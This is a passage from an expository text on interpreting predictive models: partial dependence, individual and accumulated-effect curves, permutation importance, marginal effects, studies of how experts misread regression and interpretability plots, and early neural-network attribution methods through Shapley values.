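Friedman's answer was partial dependence, which gives one curve per input for any model, including those with interactions. To compute it for x₁:

1. Choose a value v.
2. Take a copy of the data and set x₁ to v in every case, leaving the other inputs as they are.
3. Run the model on all the altered cases and average the predictions.
4. Repeat for other values of v and plot the averages.

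As a formula, with n cases,

PD₁(v) = (1/n) × sum over cases i of f(v, other inputs of case i)

Yule wrote that the other variables in his London equation were "kept constant", although they had not been. This calculation does keep them constant, but only because the changes are made inside a computer.

Here is the result for the example function in the correlated population:

| | x₁ = 0 | x₁ = 1 | Rise |
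|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction when x₂ = 0 (half of cases) | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Prediction when x₂ = 1 (half of cases) | 1 | 7 | 6 |
| Partial dependence | 0.5 | 4.5 | 4 |
| Average over cases that really have this x₁ | 0.2 | 6.0 | 5.8 |

The last two rows differ in how they weight the cases. Among cases that actually have x₁ = 1, only 20% have x₂ = 0. Partial dependence sets x₁ to 1 for every case, so the input (1,0) gets half of the weight. *Greedy Function Approximation* rejects group averages because they mix the effect of an input with the effects of whatever tends to accompany it. If the model is a sum of separate curves, partial dependence recovers each curve apart from a constant shift. If the model is a function of x₁ multiplied by a function of the other inputs, partial dependence recovers the function of x₁ up to a constant factor. Group averages don't recover these curves or functions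 unless the inputs are independent.

Unlike least squares, partial dependence weights each group by its size alone, so it still gives the true average effect of 4 in the population where the regression coefficient fell to 3.06.

### The same calculation in political science

Social scientists developed a similar method for models whose parameters were already readable. In *Making the Most of Statistical Analyses*, King, Tomz and Wittenberg (2000) complained that researchers stopped after a quick look at the signs and significance of their coefficients. They wanted results that a bright school student could understand, such as how many dollars another year of education adds to a person's income, with a margin of error.

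Their method draws 1,000 sets of coefficients from the range that the data support and calculates the quantity of interest from each set. The spread of the results shows the uncertainty. In an example using American state governments, raising the Democrats' share of the lower house from half to two-thirds was associated with about 7,000 more state employees on average, with a 95% interval of 3,000 to 12,000. In another example, a logistic model of voting included both age and age squared, whose coefficients are hard to interpret together. A plot of predicted probabilities showed that turnout rises to a plateau between the ages of about 45 and 65 and then declines.

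In these calculations, King and colleagues held the other inputs at their means, whereas partial dependence leaves each case with its own values. The choice makes no difference in a linear model, but it does in a logistic one. The treatment in the section on odds ratios raised recovery from 20% to 50% in severe cases and from 50% to 80% in mild ones, so every patient gained 30 points. A patient of average severity, halfway between the two, has a predicted probability of 33% without treatment and 67% with it, a gain of about 33 points. Averaging over the actual patients gives the correct gain of 30 points.

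An average marginal effect is an average of this second kind. For a yes/no input, it is the difference between the two ends of the partial dependence curve, which is 4 for x₁ in the example. For a numerical input, it is the slope of the prediction at each case's actual values, averaged over the cases. This average can hide the shape of the relationship. If the outcome is x² and the cases are spread evenly between −1 and 1, the average marginal effect is zero, as the regression slope was, even though the partial dependence curve is U-shaped.

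Arel-Bundock, Greifer and Heiss (2024), in *How to Interpret Statistical Models Using marginaleffects for R and Python*, point out that the terms for these quantities, such as "marginal effects" and "conditional effects", are inconsistent across disciplines. Their software puts the quantities into one framework, and *Package 'marginaleffects'* (2025) lists support for more than 100 classes of statistical and machine-learning models. *A formal framework for generalized reporting methods in parametric settings* (2022) treats prediction plots, marginal plots and partial dependence plots as versions of one technique. But some people use "marginal plot" for partial dependence and others for the plain group averages, so a marginal plot of x₁ could show a rise of 4 or of 5.8.

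### Individual curves

In the example, the partial dependence of x₁ rises by 4, but no case has a prediction that would rise by 4. Averaging can even remove an effect altogether. Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues (2013), in *Peeking Inside the Black Box*, generated 1,000 cases from

outcome = 0.2x₁ − 5x₂ + 10x₂ × (1 if x₃ ≥ 0, otherwise 0) + noise

with each input spread evenly between −1 and 1. The slope for x₂ is −5 in half of the cases and +5 in the other half. A boosted model learned this well, but its partial dependence on x₂ was nearly flat, which a reader would take to mean that x₂ hardly matters.

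To fix this, they skipped the averaging and plotted a curve for every case, which they called an individual conditional expectation curve. For this model, the plot shows one bundle of lines rising and another falling. The partial dependence curve is the average of all of them. If the model has no interactions involving the input, the individual curves are parallel. A partial dependence plot alone cannot show whether they are.

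Goldstein and colleagues also fitted a random forest to house prices around Boston. Partial dependence on the age of an area's houses was almost flat, with perhaps a slight decline. When they shifted the individual curves to start from the same point, the curves fanned out. Predicted prices tended to rise with age in areas where houses had many rooms and to fall where they had few. The differences were as large as 14% of the range of prices.

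Friedman had already suggested plotting a few such curves as a check on the average. A thousand curves are no longer a short summary, and Goldstein and colleagues drew only a fraction of theirs in one figure to keep it readable. As a shorter alternative, they proposed plotting how much the slopes of the individual curves vary at each value of the input. In the Boston model, the slopes were all close to zero for houses younger than about 60 years and diverged after that, so a reader would know to look for an interaction above that age.

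### Cases that do not exist

The other main fault of partial dependence is that step 2 of the calculation can create impossible combinations of inputs. Suppose a model predicts income from age and years of work experience. To find the partial dependence at age 20, an analyst sets everyone's age to 20, even for people with 40 years of experience. The average then includes the model's predictions for these impossible workers.

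The data do not constrain such numbers. In the extreme example from the first section, where every case was (0,0) or (1,1), the functions 7x₁, 7x₂ and 3x₁ + 4x₂ all fitted perfectly. As x₁ goes from 0 to 1, their partial dependence on x₁ rises by 7, 0 and 3 respectively. Each curve describes its own function correctly, but none of them is evidence of how the outcome actually depends on x₁.

In *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models*, Apley (2016) tested how much correlated inputs distort partial dependence in realistic models. In each of 50 runs, he generated 200 new cases in which x₁ and x₂ were nearly equal and the outcome was x₁ + x₂² plus a little noise, then trained a small neural network on them. The networks predicted almost as well as the noise allowed, but on many of the runs their partial dependence curves were too inaccurate to be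 useful, because the curves averaged in predictions for cases where one input was high and the other low. Such cases did not occur in the training data.

His alternative, accumulated local effects, moves each case only a short distance:

1. Divide the range of x₁ into intervals that contain equal numbers of cases.
2. For each case, compute the prediction with x₁ at the top of its interval, and subtract the prediction with x₁ at the bottom. Leave the other inputs alone.
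3. Average these differences within each interval.
4. Add up the averages from left to right, then shift the curve so that its mean over the data is zero.

For a 43-year-old with 20 years of experience, the model might make one prediction at age 40 and another at 45, but never one at age 20. Subtracting one prediction from the other also removes the influence of the other input. For x₁ + x₂², the difference equals the width of the interval, because the same x₂² appears in both predictions. Plain group averages also stay close to real cases, but they would show roughly x₁ + x₁², which combines the effects of both inputs. In all 50 of Apley's runs, the accumulated curves were close to the truth. They also need only two predictions per case, while a partial dependence curve with 50 points needs 50.

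Accumulated local effects are now commonly used. For example, *BRP-GABLE* (2026) presents a rule-based prediction method that also handles survival times. It uses accumulated local effects with 20 intervals to show how each numerical input changes the logarithm of a patient's relative hazard.

Accumulated local effects can also mislead, because they join short pieces from different cases into a curve that no single case may follow. Suppose the model is x₁ × x₂, and both inputs have bell-shaped distributions around zero and are positively correlated. Every individual curve for x₁ is a straight line with a slope equal to that case's x₂. Cases with low x₁ tend to have negative x₂, and cases with high x₁ tend to have positive x₂, so the average slope goes from negative to positive and the accumulated curve is a U. The partial dependence curve is flat, which also fails to show how x₁ affects individual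 predictions. Apley considers the choice between the two largely academic, because neither curve should be read on its own when the interaction is this strong. Accumulated local effects also need inputs with many values. A yes/no input allows only a single step from 0 to 1, and the result for x₁ in the earlier example function is again 4.

Individual curves also help with this problem. Goldstein and colleagues mark each curve with a dot at the case's real value, and the parts of a curve far from its dot are less reliable.

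### Permutation importance

When a model has hundreds of inputs, there are too many curves to look at, so analysts usually start by ranking the inputs. To compute the most widely known ranking, Breiman's, the analyst shuffles one input's values among cases that the model was not fitted to, runs the model again, and measures how much its error grows. If the error barely changes, the model makes little use of that input for those cases.

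In the hepatitis data, this calculation picked out inputs 12 and 17. A forest using either one alone was wrong for 14.3% of patients, and using both was no better. The two are highly correlated, so either can replace the other. This also explained why an earlier, conventional selection of inputs had been unstable. When Persi Diaconis and Bradley Efron repeated that selection on 500 resampled versions of the data, none of the four inputs originally selected was chosen in more than 60% of them. They warned readers not to take the selected inputs too seriously. Breiman found that input 12 or 17 appeared in seven of the ten selections they had printed, usually without the other.

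So an important input is not necessarily one that anybody needs to measure. The example function makes the difference plain. Suppose the outcome equals f exactly, so that the model starts with no error, and take the correlated population:

| What happens to x₁ | Average squared error |
|---|---|
| Shuffle it among all cases | 10 |
| Shuffle it only among cases with the same x₂ | 6.4 |
| Remove it and fit the best model on x₂ alone | 3.2 |

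Shuffling among all cases raises the proportion of mixed cases from 20% to 50%, so much of the 10 comes from combinations that are rare in the population. Removing x₁ and refitting has the smallest effect because x₂ contains much of the same information. *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* (2025) reports that measures like the first two often give drastically different results when inputs are highly correlated, and that each has serious shortcomings. Anyone who publishes a ranking should therefore say which of these questions it answers.

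### A model that looks neutral

*Why You Should Not Trust Interpretations in Machine Learning* (Xin, Hooker and Huang, 2024) describes guidance for American insurance regulators under which companies that use tree-based models are expected to submit plots of how each input relates to the outcome. An insurer might therefore have a reason to want a flat curve. The paper shows that someone can alter a discriminatory model so that its partial dependence plots look neutral while nearly all of its predictions for real people stay the same. It demonstrates this with car insurance claims and with COMPAS, a data set on criminal defendants in the United States.

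The alteration works because partial dependence averages over different effects and relies on unrealistic inputs. An auditor who inspects the data will find nothing wrong. A plot that a company submits about its own model is therefore weak evidence that the model treats people equally. An auditor who can run the model should compare its predictions for real customers. A method that stays close to real cases also makes this kind of concealment harder.

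### When a curve shows a cause

A partial dependence plot describes the model, but Zhao and Hastie (2019), in *Causal Interpretations of Black-Box Models*, noticed that Friedman's formula is identical to one that the computer scientist Judea Pearl published in 1993 for estimating the effect of an intervention. Both formulas average predictions over the distribution of the other variables while holding one variable fixed. The curve therefore estimates a causal effect whenever Pearl's conditions hold.

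Zhao and Hastie list three requirements. The model must predict well, the analyst needs a suitable plot, and someone has to know enough about the subject to draw a diagram of what causes what. The other inputs must then satisfy what Pearl called the back-door criterion, which has two parts:

- The input of interest must not affect any of the other inputs.
- The other inputs must block every "back-door path", meaning a chain of causes that connects the input to the outcome and begins with an arrow pointing into the input. Such a chain usually runs through a common cause, as poverty could be for smoking and stroke.

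The stroke example from the section on regression fails the first part because smoking raises blood pressure. Partial dependence on smoking rises by 3 points, the direct effect, rather than 5, the total effect, because the calculation leaves everyone's blood pressure unchanged. Reading the 3 points as the total effect would be the Table 2 fallacy, even with a more flexible model.

Zhao and Hastie tried a causal interpretation of models of Boston house prices, using data that economists had collected to find out what people would pay for clean air. They assumed that air pollution does not affect any of the other inputs, such as crime or the number of rooms, and that no common cause was missing. In three kinds of model, predicted prices hardly changed as nitrogen oxides rose to about 0.67 on the data's scale, then dropped. The economists had assumed a smooth relation. Zhao and Hastie left open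 whether the drop is causal or comes from an unmeasured variable, which cannot be determined from a plot of the model.

### Margins of error

Regression coefficients have come with standard errors since Yule's time, but partial dependence plots often have none. Xin and colleagues list this among the plots' limitations, since a smooth line looks equally reliable whether the model fits well or badly. Apley's 50 networks show how much a curve can move when only the sample changes, and an analyst with one data set would have seen only one of the 50.

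A common remedy is to resample the cases, compute the curve again each time and plot the spread. The spread includes the uncertainty in the model only if the analyst also refits the model on every sample. Another remedy is to use a method that produces many plausible models. *Green Finance and Carbon Emissions* (2025) uses Bayesian additive regression trees, which generate a large collection of tree models, each appearing in proportion to how well it agrees with the data and some prior assumptions. To draw a band around a partial dependence curve, the study replaces each case's prediction with a low or high quantile of its predictions across the collection, then averages over cases. This tends to give a wider band than averaging over cases within each model and then taking quantiles, because errors for different cases partly cancel in an average.

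Confidence intervals for permutation importance are often too narrow. Analysts often refit the model on many random subsets of the data, recalculate the importance each time and treat the results as independent, even though the subsets share many of the same cases. *xplainfi* (2026) describes software that includes a correction, which widens the intervals to allow for this overlap. In its example with correlated inputs, the corrected intervals are much wider than the uncorrected ones. The uncorrected intervals are not valid for inference, and even the corrected ones do not reliably contain the true value as often as they should.

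## How the summaries became standard, and how well readers understand them

When Yule published his London equation in 1899, hardly anyone outside the study of heredity had used multiple regression. A century later it was the main tool in the leading economics journals, and authors reported their results in nearly the same form. Textbooks, software and, in some fields, written rules spread the standard summaries. Researchers have since found that readers understand these summaries less well than their wide use would suggest.

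### Textbooks and printed tables

Yule's textbook went through fourteen editions between 1911 and 1958. According to Corielli, it became so familiar that people used its results without citing it. In 1931, for example, the economist Ragnar Frisch and a co-author corrected another writer's partial correlation formulas by appealing to those "given by Yule", without naming a book or paper. This helps explain why Yule's theorem was later named after Frisch and Waugh. Maurice Kendall, who worked on the later editions, wrote in an obituary of Yule that only a student of history would still look up the original papers.

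The book lacked most of Fisher's theory of how far chance could move a coefficient. Researchers learned that from Fisher's own *Statistical Methods for Research Workers* (1925), a manual for biologists that relied on worked examples and gave few proofs. Its tables let readers look up values that were difficult to calculate. For the plants in two pots from the section on variance, F was 16.7, and the t-statistic is its square root, about 4.1, with six degrees of freedom. The table shows that chance alone would then take t beyond 2.447 in either direction 5% of the time, and beyond 3.707 only 1% of the time, so a botanist could quickly see that 4.1 exceeded both values.

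The table had columns for only a few round probabilities, so researchers got used to reporting which of these their p-value fell below. Fisher called 5% a convenient limit. *High Incorrect Use of the Standard Error of the Mean (SEM)* points out that giving a 95% interval instead of a 90% one is just a choice that became a convention. The convention is still useful because readers can compare intervals from different papers without recalculating them.

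### Software and written rules

Statistical packages then automated the whole calculation. SPSS, released in 1968, and later packages such as Stata print coefficients, standard errors, t-statistics and R-squared for any regression a user requests, even if the user could not have calculated them by hand.

Soyer and Hogarth (2010), in *Econometrics and decision making*, examined 441 articles that four leading economics journals published between 1998 and 2007. More than 70% of the empirical analyses used some form of regression. The usual table had coefficients with their standard errors or t-statistics, the number of observations and R-squared. Fewer than 10% of the studies gave s, the typical size of the equation's errors. A reader can work it out from

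s = (standard deviation of the outcome) × √(1 − R-squared)

but more than 40% of the articles with linear regressions left out at least one of the two numbers on the right.

The format had barely changed since the 1950s, although the share of empirical articles in these journals had risen from about 25% to 50%. Soyer and Hogarth could not establish when or why it arose. The journals' submission guidelines did not require it, and only one of the econometrics textbooks they mention explained how to present results. Software probably helped to preserve it, because the packages lay out their results much as published tables do. They print more statistics than a paper has room for, so authors pick a handful.

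In other fields, the rules are written down. The journal *Psychological Science* tells authors to report effect sizes with their major results. In medicine, the CONSORT statement, a checklist for reports of randomised trials that dates from 1996, includes the size of each effect and a measure of its precision among the items to report. Since 2010 it has also recommended giving both absolute and relative effects for yes/no outcomes. An author who followed this advice in the catheterization study would have printed the referral rates next to the odds ratio.

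Researchers in empirical finance usually depend much less on reading coefficients. When they find that a variable predicts stock returns, they simulate a portfolio that uses it and report how much more money it would have made. In most of economics, by contrast, a variable often counted as important because its t-statistic passed a threshold. Soyer and Hogarth cite Deirdre McCloskey and Stephen Ziliak's study of 1980s articles in the *American Economic Review*, which found widespread confusion between statistical significance and economic importance.

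### Why strangers accept the same numbers

In *Trust in Numbers* (1995), the historian Theodore Porter argued that people turn to fixed numerical procedures when they cannot rely on personal trust. Experts who know one another can settle a question by judgement, but officials who face suspicious outsiders need a method that anyone can check. One of his main cases is the US Army Corps of Engineers, whose cost-benefit calculations for dams and harbours became more uniform as railways, power companies and rival agencies challenged its projects. British actuaries in the 1850s had enough standing to resist fixed rules. They told a parliamentary committee that no formula could replace an actuary's judgement of whether an insurance company was sound.

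Alain Desrosières, a statistician at the French national statistics office, argued in *The Politics of Large Numbers* (1993) that people must first agree on what to count. A figure for unemployment, for example, requires officials to treat very different people as equivalent. Yule's study of pauperism relied on such an agreement, because it defined a pauper as someone who received relief. A union that refused out-relief would have fewer paupers if the applicants stayed away from the workhouse, even if nobody had become less poor. Some of the association between out-relief and pauperism may therefore come from how officials counted paupers.

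Porter's explanation fits public agencies better than economics journals, where a uniform format took hold without any rule or obvious pressure from outsiders. Standard numbers also do not always settle disputes. Harry Marks's history of American drug trials, *The Progress of Experiment* (1997), covers a randomised trial that in 1970 reported more deaths from heart disease among diabetics taking tolbutamide than among those taking a placebo. Physicians who prescribed the drug attacked the trial's design and analysis for years, and a special warning did not appear on the label until 1984.

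Researchers also make judgements before the software prints anything. *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis* describes a project in which 73 teams used the same data to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policies. They fitted 1,253 different models and found effects ranging from strongly negative to strongly positive. Many of the choices behind these differences were so small that the researchers did not notice making them. Someone who saw only one of the coefficients could interpret it by the usual rules and still not know how much it depended on such choices.

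Porter's claim holds up well in a weaker form, which is that standard numbers let strangers check one another's work and say exactly where they disagree. Freedman never met Yule, but almost a century later he could refit the London equation, confirm the arithmetic and object specifically to the causal conclusion.

### Certainty about an average

The standard errors in a regression table show how precisely the data determine each coefficient, not how much individual outcomes vary around the fitted line. For the Portuguese pupils in the first section, the slope was 0.77 with a 95% interval of 0.63 to 0.91, so pupils with higher grades in Portuguese almost certainly do better in maths on average. But the line typically missed a pupil's maths grade by four points. If two pupils are one point apart in Portuguese and the errors are roughly bell-shaped, the pupil with the higher Portuguese grade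 has only a 55% chance of also having the higher maths grade. For that chance to reach 95%, the two would have to be about 12 points apart on a 20-point scale. Data on a million more pupils would narrow the interval for the slope to almost nothing but would hardly change the 55% chance.

Soyer and Hogarth tested how well academic economists understood regression results. They wrote to 3,013 people at 113 economics departments, and 257 completed the survey. Some of them saw standard output from a regression with one input, X. Its coefficient was 1.001, with a 95% interval of 0.936 to 1.067, and R-squared was 0.50. One question asked how large X must be for a person to have a 95% chance of a positive outcome. 72% gave an answer below 10, which was far too small, and most respondents thought any small positive amount would be enough.

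Another question asked for the probability that a person with X = 1 would have an outcome above 0.936, the lower end of the coefficient's interval. The correct answer was 51%, because outcomes varied far more than the coefficient did. Yet 60% of the economists put it above 80%, as if the interval for the coefficient were the range of likely outcomes. When the question used 1.001 instead, 84% were right. This suggests that they were paying attention, but not that they understood the difference, because the answer is about 50% whichever range they used.

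Other groups gave nearly the same answers when R-squared was 0.25 and outcomes were much less predictable. Adding a scatter plot and the value of s helped somewhat, but around half of the economists still ignored the variation in outcomes. The groups that saw only the scatter plot were the most accurate and took less time, though many of their members objected that nobody could answer the questions without the coefficients.

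The study was published in 2012 as Soyer and Hogarth's *The illusion of predictability: How regression statistics mislead experts*. Only 9% of the invited economists replied, and nobody knows whether the others would have done better. Scatter plots could not simply replace regression tables, because a plot of the outcome against one input mixes that input's effect with the effects of any correlated inputs. Soyer and Hogarth recommended printing graphs alongside the statistics and giving readers online simulations where they could try different values.

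Zhang, Heck and colleagues (2023), in *An illusion of predictability in scientific results*, found the same confusion among medical professionals, data scientists and university faculty. In three preregistered, randomised experiments, participants saw the same scientific findings in graphs that showed either the margins of error around the averages, the spread of individual outcomes, or both. Those who saw only the margins of error tended to overestimate treatment effects considerably. Those who saw both were more accurate.

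Dean Eckles (2023), in *confusions about inference prediction and probability of superiority*, accepts this finding but criticises one of the measures behind it, the probability of superiority. This is the chance that a random treated person has a better outcome than a random untreated one. People easily mistake it for the chance that the treatment helps. Suppose a course of lessons raised every pupil's maths grade by 0.77. The course would help everyone, but among pupils with the same Portuguese grade, one who had taken it would have only a 55% chance of outscoring one who had not.

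One of the two probabilities can be above one half while the other is below it. Eckles repeats an example in which three patients would score 5, 1 and 3 without a treatment and 0, 2 and 4 with it. Two of the three benefit, but a random treated score is higher than a random untreated score only one time in three.

Eckles also questions how often someone choosing a treatment needs to know how much individual outcomes vary. A health service that treats thousands of people will get roughly the average effect. But a head teacher who hopes a new programme will put her school visibly ahead of its neighbours does need to know about the variation, because other differences between schools will probably hide a small average gain.

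### Error bars and intervals

Graphs add to the confusion because error bars can show either a standard deviation or a standard error. *Common misconceptions about data analysis and statistics* explains that a standard deviation measures how much individual values vary, while the standard error of an average is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the sample size. In a large sample, the standard error can therefore be small even when individual values vary widely. *Revealing undergraduate biology students' conception of variability and error bars within graphing* cites a survey in which 31.5% of published authors misread error bars when judging significance.

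Authors also confuse the standard error with the standard deviation in their own papers. *The Standard Error/Standard Deviation Mix-Up* describes how this can distort a meta-analysis, which combines the results of many studies. Researchers often put the studies on a common scale by dividing each effect by the standard deviation. In a group of 25 people, the standard error is one fifth of the standard deviation, so dividing by the standard error instead makes the effect look five times as large.

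Readers can also conclude too little from an interval. In *Crossing the null does not mean "no effect"*, Agarwal and colleagues gave 18 clinical results to 109 doctors and trainees in internal medicine at a Canadian university in early 2025. When the best estimate showed a benefit or harm, between 81% and 98% said there was an effect if the interval excluded zero effect, but only 13% to 18% did if the interval included it. Some of the others may have meant that the study had not established an effect, which would be reasonable. But it is a mistake to take such a result as evidence that a drug does nothing, because the interval may also include a large benefit.

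Better presentation helps readers understand these summaries. *Putting scientific results in perspective* reports experiments in which people who saw only the difference between two averages overestimated how well treatments worked, and adding confidence intervals could make this worse. Statements about the variation between individuals substantially reduced the error, as did comparisons with familiar differences, such as the difference in height between people of different ages.

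### Seeing the coefficients

A coefficient is also supposed to help people understand the model itself. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested this with 3,800 people recruited online, who estimated New York apartment prices with help from a linear model. The model used either two inputs or eight, and some people saw its coefficients while others saw only its predictions. The apartments and predictions were the same for everyone, so any difference in behaviour had to come from the presentation.

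In the first experiment, 1,250 people each judged twelve apartments. Before seeing the model's price for each apartment, they guessed what it would be. Those who saw a model with two visible coefficients guessed best, as expected. But they followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw a black box with eight inputs, even though they reported slightly more confidence in the model. On typical apartments, participants in every group would have done better on average by accepting the model's price.

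The last apartment, which was invented, had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, so it priced the apartment much too high. People who could see the coefficients corrected this mistake less than people who could not. The result was the same in a second experiment with 750 new participants and prices closer to the American average.

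Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the coefficients distracted people from the apartment's odd layout. In a third experiment, 1,000 participants gave their own estimates before seeing any model, and those with visible coefficients then corrected its mistakes better than in the earlier experiments. In a fourth, some participants saw a note pointing out unusual apartments, and the disadvantage of visible coefficients almost disappeared.

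The type of mistake may also matter. The model overpriced because it had no interaction between bathrooms and bedrooms. Readers can see from a list of coefficients what a model includes, but they have to work out for themselves what it leaves out. The participants were also members of the public, and a property valuer might have spotted the problem immediately.

A more recent experiment gives weak evidence that transparency helps. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025), participants predicted the demand for bicycles with help from either a black box or a model whose plots showed how each input affected the prediction. Participants who saw the plots made smaller errors on average, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.09).

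### Data scientists and their plots

In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) watched eleven data scientists at a large technology company examine a model that used American census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. Six worked with an additive model. The other five used SHAP, a software package that divides each prediction among the inputs, to examine a model made of boosted trees. The researchers had planted faults in the data and asked questions that gave the participants a chance to notice them. Anyone who expressed confusion or suspicion got credit.

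| Problem | How it appeared in the task | Noticed by |
|---|---|---|
| Missing values | For 10% of high earners, age replaced by the average, 38 | 4 of 11 |
| Old data | A model built on 1994 data, proposed for use today | 10 of 11 |
| Duplicate categories | Three names for federal employees | 1 of 11 |
| Redundant inputs | Education recorded in two ways | 3 of 11 |
| Arbitrary categories | Working hours grouped into wide bands | 3 of 11 |
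| Too few examples | Improvements requested on the basis of 20 errors | 8 of 11 |

Most participants noticed two of the six problems, both of which were nearly given away in the wording of the questions. To find the other four, participants had to become suspicious of a plot, and at most four people did. Replacing the missing ages had produced a spike in predicted income at exactly 38. One participant saw the spike and said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." On average, participants rated their confidence that they understood the plots at 5.6 out of 7.

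Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with experience in machine learning. About half saw plots with the input names rearranged, so that the least important inputs appeared most important. These people had less confidence in the model, which was the right reaction. But few people in either group voiced any suspicion, and about two thirds of all respondents rated the model as more ready for use than not. Some found it reassuring just that detailed charts existed.

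People who worked with the additive model read their plots more accurately than those who used SHAP. This may be partly because each curve in an additive model is part of the model, whereas SHAP calculates its values from a separate model that users do not see.

Studies from 2025 have found similar problems with other plots. One of them, *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?*, compared six ways of displaying the predictions of biased models. The individual curve from the previous section was among the hardest to understand, with a comprehension score of 23.9 against 41.2 for the best method. People still trusted it the most. Across the study, people with better comprehension reported less trust, which is encouraging because these models did not deserve it.

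Interactions seem to be especially hard to show. The people who tested the tool in *FINCH* (2025) all had extensive machine learning experience, and nearly all knew partial dependence plots well. They all struggled with the tool's display of interactions, and only three eventually felt they understood it.

### What training changes

Among the economists in Soyer and Hogarth's survey who saw regression statistics, professors did no better than junior staff, and people who often used regression did no better than people who rarely did. Specialists did better, with statisticians giving correct answers 64% of the time, financial economists 56% and econometricians 51%, compared with 35% overall. Kaur and colleagues also found that more experienced data scientists were less inclined to approve a model with nonsensical plots. In the project with 1,253 models, however, researchers with greater expertise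 did not reach more similar results.

People can also use a summary they do not fully understand. *The explanation dialogues* (2025) asked experts what kinds of explanation European data protection law requires when a company makes an automated decision about someone. Several found the study's SHAP plots confusing or possibly misleading. Yet one thought customers could still use such a plot to see where to ask further questions, and could contest the decision without understanding it.

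In practice, the standard summaries have made models legible mainly to a trained minority, who agree on how to calculate and interpret them. Other readers rely on this minority to catch mistakes, which remain common even among experts. This reliance can still work reasonably well when the necessary numbers are published. Schwartz, Woloshin and Welch needed only the referral rates to correct the misreading of the catheterization study, which they did within five months.

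## Attributing a neural network's output to its inputs

By the early 1990s, people were fitting neural networks to problems they would once have handled with regression, and some of them wanted a substitute for regression coefficients. They built measures from a network's weights and from the slopes of its output with respect to its inputs, and later from its predictions with some inputs left out. Many of these measures are attributions, which divide a single prediction among the inputs. Others rank the inputs for the model as a whole.

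### Multiplying the weights

David Garson published the best-known early measure in 1991, for networks with one layer of hidden units. It splits the size of each hidden unit's weight to the output, ignoring sign, among the inputs in proportion to the size of their weights into that unit. Each input's portions are then added up over all the hidden units and expressed as a percentage of the total.

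Another measure, the connection weight approach, keeps the signs. It multiplies the weights along each path and adds up the products:

connection weight of xᵢ = sum over hidden units j of (weight from xᵢ to j) × (weight from j to output)

Mendez, Broadhurst and Reinke point out in *Migrating from partial least squares discriminant analysis to artificial neural networks* (2020) that this equals a regression coefficient exactly when the units are linear, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is itself a weighted sum.

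In 2002 the ecologists Julian Olden and Donald Jackson added a significance test. They repeatedly shuffled the outcomes among the cases, retrained the network from the same starting weights and recalculated the measures. An input counted as significant if its measure in the network trained on the real data was more extreme than nearly all of those from the shuffled data.

Olden, Joy and Death then tested the measures on simulated data, where they knew each input's true importance (*An accurate comparison of methods for quantifying variable importance*, 2004). Rankings from connection weights had an average similarity of 0.92 to the true ranking, while other methods scored between 0.28 and 0.74. Garson's measure did worst, although ecologists used it more than any other.

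So products of weights can work, but they depend on how a network happens to be built. Networks A and B from the first section give the same outputs for all four cases of the example function. If each direct link counts as a path through a hidden unit of its own, the measures are

| | Network A: x₁, x₂ | Network B: x₁, x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Garson's measure | 57%, 43% | 36%, 64% |
| Connection weights | 6, 5 | 6, 1 |

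Garson's measure ranks x₁ first in one network and x₂ first in the other. Connection weights rank x₁ first in both, but x₂ looks almost as important as x₁ in network A and minor in network B.

Mak and Blanning (1998), in *An Empirical Measure of Element Contribution in Neural Networks*, also faulted both kinds of measure for leaving out the slope of the hidden units. A logistic unit, whose output z runs from 0 to 1, has a slope of z(1 − z), which is 0.25 when z is 0.5 but only about 0.01 when z is 0.99. Large weights into a unit that is nearly always fully on therefore have little effect. Mak and Blanning multiplied each path by the unit's average slope over the data.

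They tried the measures on a network trained on the judgements of 36 business students about when to launch a new product. Logistic regression and two other conventional methods ranked expected growth in demand first. All three network measures, including their own, ranked the firm's position in its industry first. The reason for the difference was unclear, and nobody knew the students' true rule, so the comparison could not show which ranking was right.

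### The slope at a single case

Another approach is to ignore the weights and measure how the output responds to a small change in each input. In *Neural Nets Tell Why* (1991), Klimasauskas explained it to programmers with an invented credit applicant. The network scores the applicant 0.30, and approval requires 0.50. Raising the applicant's income by 10% lifts the score to 0.60, cutting expenses by 10% lifts it to 0.40, and owning a home instead of renting lifts it to 0.31. Low income is therefore the main reason for the refusal. Klimasauskas warned that the figures apply only to this applicant, and that an input with no effect here might have a large effect when the other inputs have different values.

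As the changes shrink towards zero, these ratios become the gradient, which lists the slope of the output with respect to each input. In a linear model, the gradient is the same everywhere and consists of the coefficients. For the example function, it is 2 and 1 at (0,0), and 6 and 5 at (1,1).

In image recognition, each pixel is an input. Researchers coloured the pixels by the size of their slopes and called the result a saliency map. The maps were often noisy, so researchers devised variants that gave cleaner pictures. They judged these variants partly by whether they highlighted the object in the image.

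In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Julius Adebayo and colleagues tested the maps by replacing a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer. The network could no longer recognise anything, so a map of what it had learned should have changed completely. Maps from plain gradients did change, but those from guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative signals on their way back through the network, stayed nearly the same. They resembled the output of an edge detector, which uses no trained network. The test ruled out particular variants, not gradients in general, but it showed that a convincing map was poor evidence of what a network had learned.

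### Shapley values

The slopes at (1,1) add up to 11, but the prediction there is 7, only 3.9 above the average of 3.1 in the correlated population. The sum is too large because both slopes include the interaction. People who want to explain a prediction often want shares that add up to it.

The American mathematician Lloyd Shapley had solved a similar problem in 1953, when he asked how to divide a team's winnings among members whose contributions depend on who else is playing. In 2017 Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee applied his solution to predictions under the name SHAP. Let v(S) be the expected prediction when only the inputs in the group S are known, and let d be the number of inputs. The share of input i is

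φᵢ = sum over groups S without i of [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

Here |S| is the number of inputs in S. The formula adds the inputs one at a time, records how much v rises when i joins, and averages over every possible order. Shapley proved that no other formula satisfies these four axioms:

- **Efficiency:** the shares add up to the prediction minus the average prediction.
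- **Symmetry:** two inputs that add the same amount to every group get equal shares.
- **Dummy:** an input that never adds anything gets zero.
- **Additivity:** if v is the sum of two other functions of the group, each share is the sum of the shares for those two.

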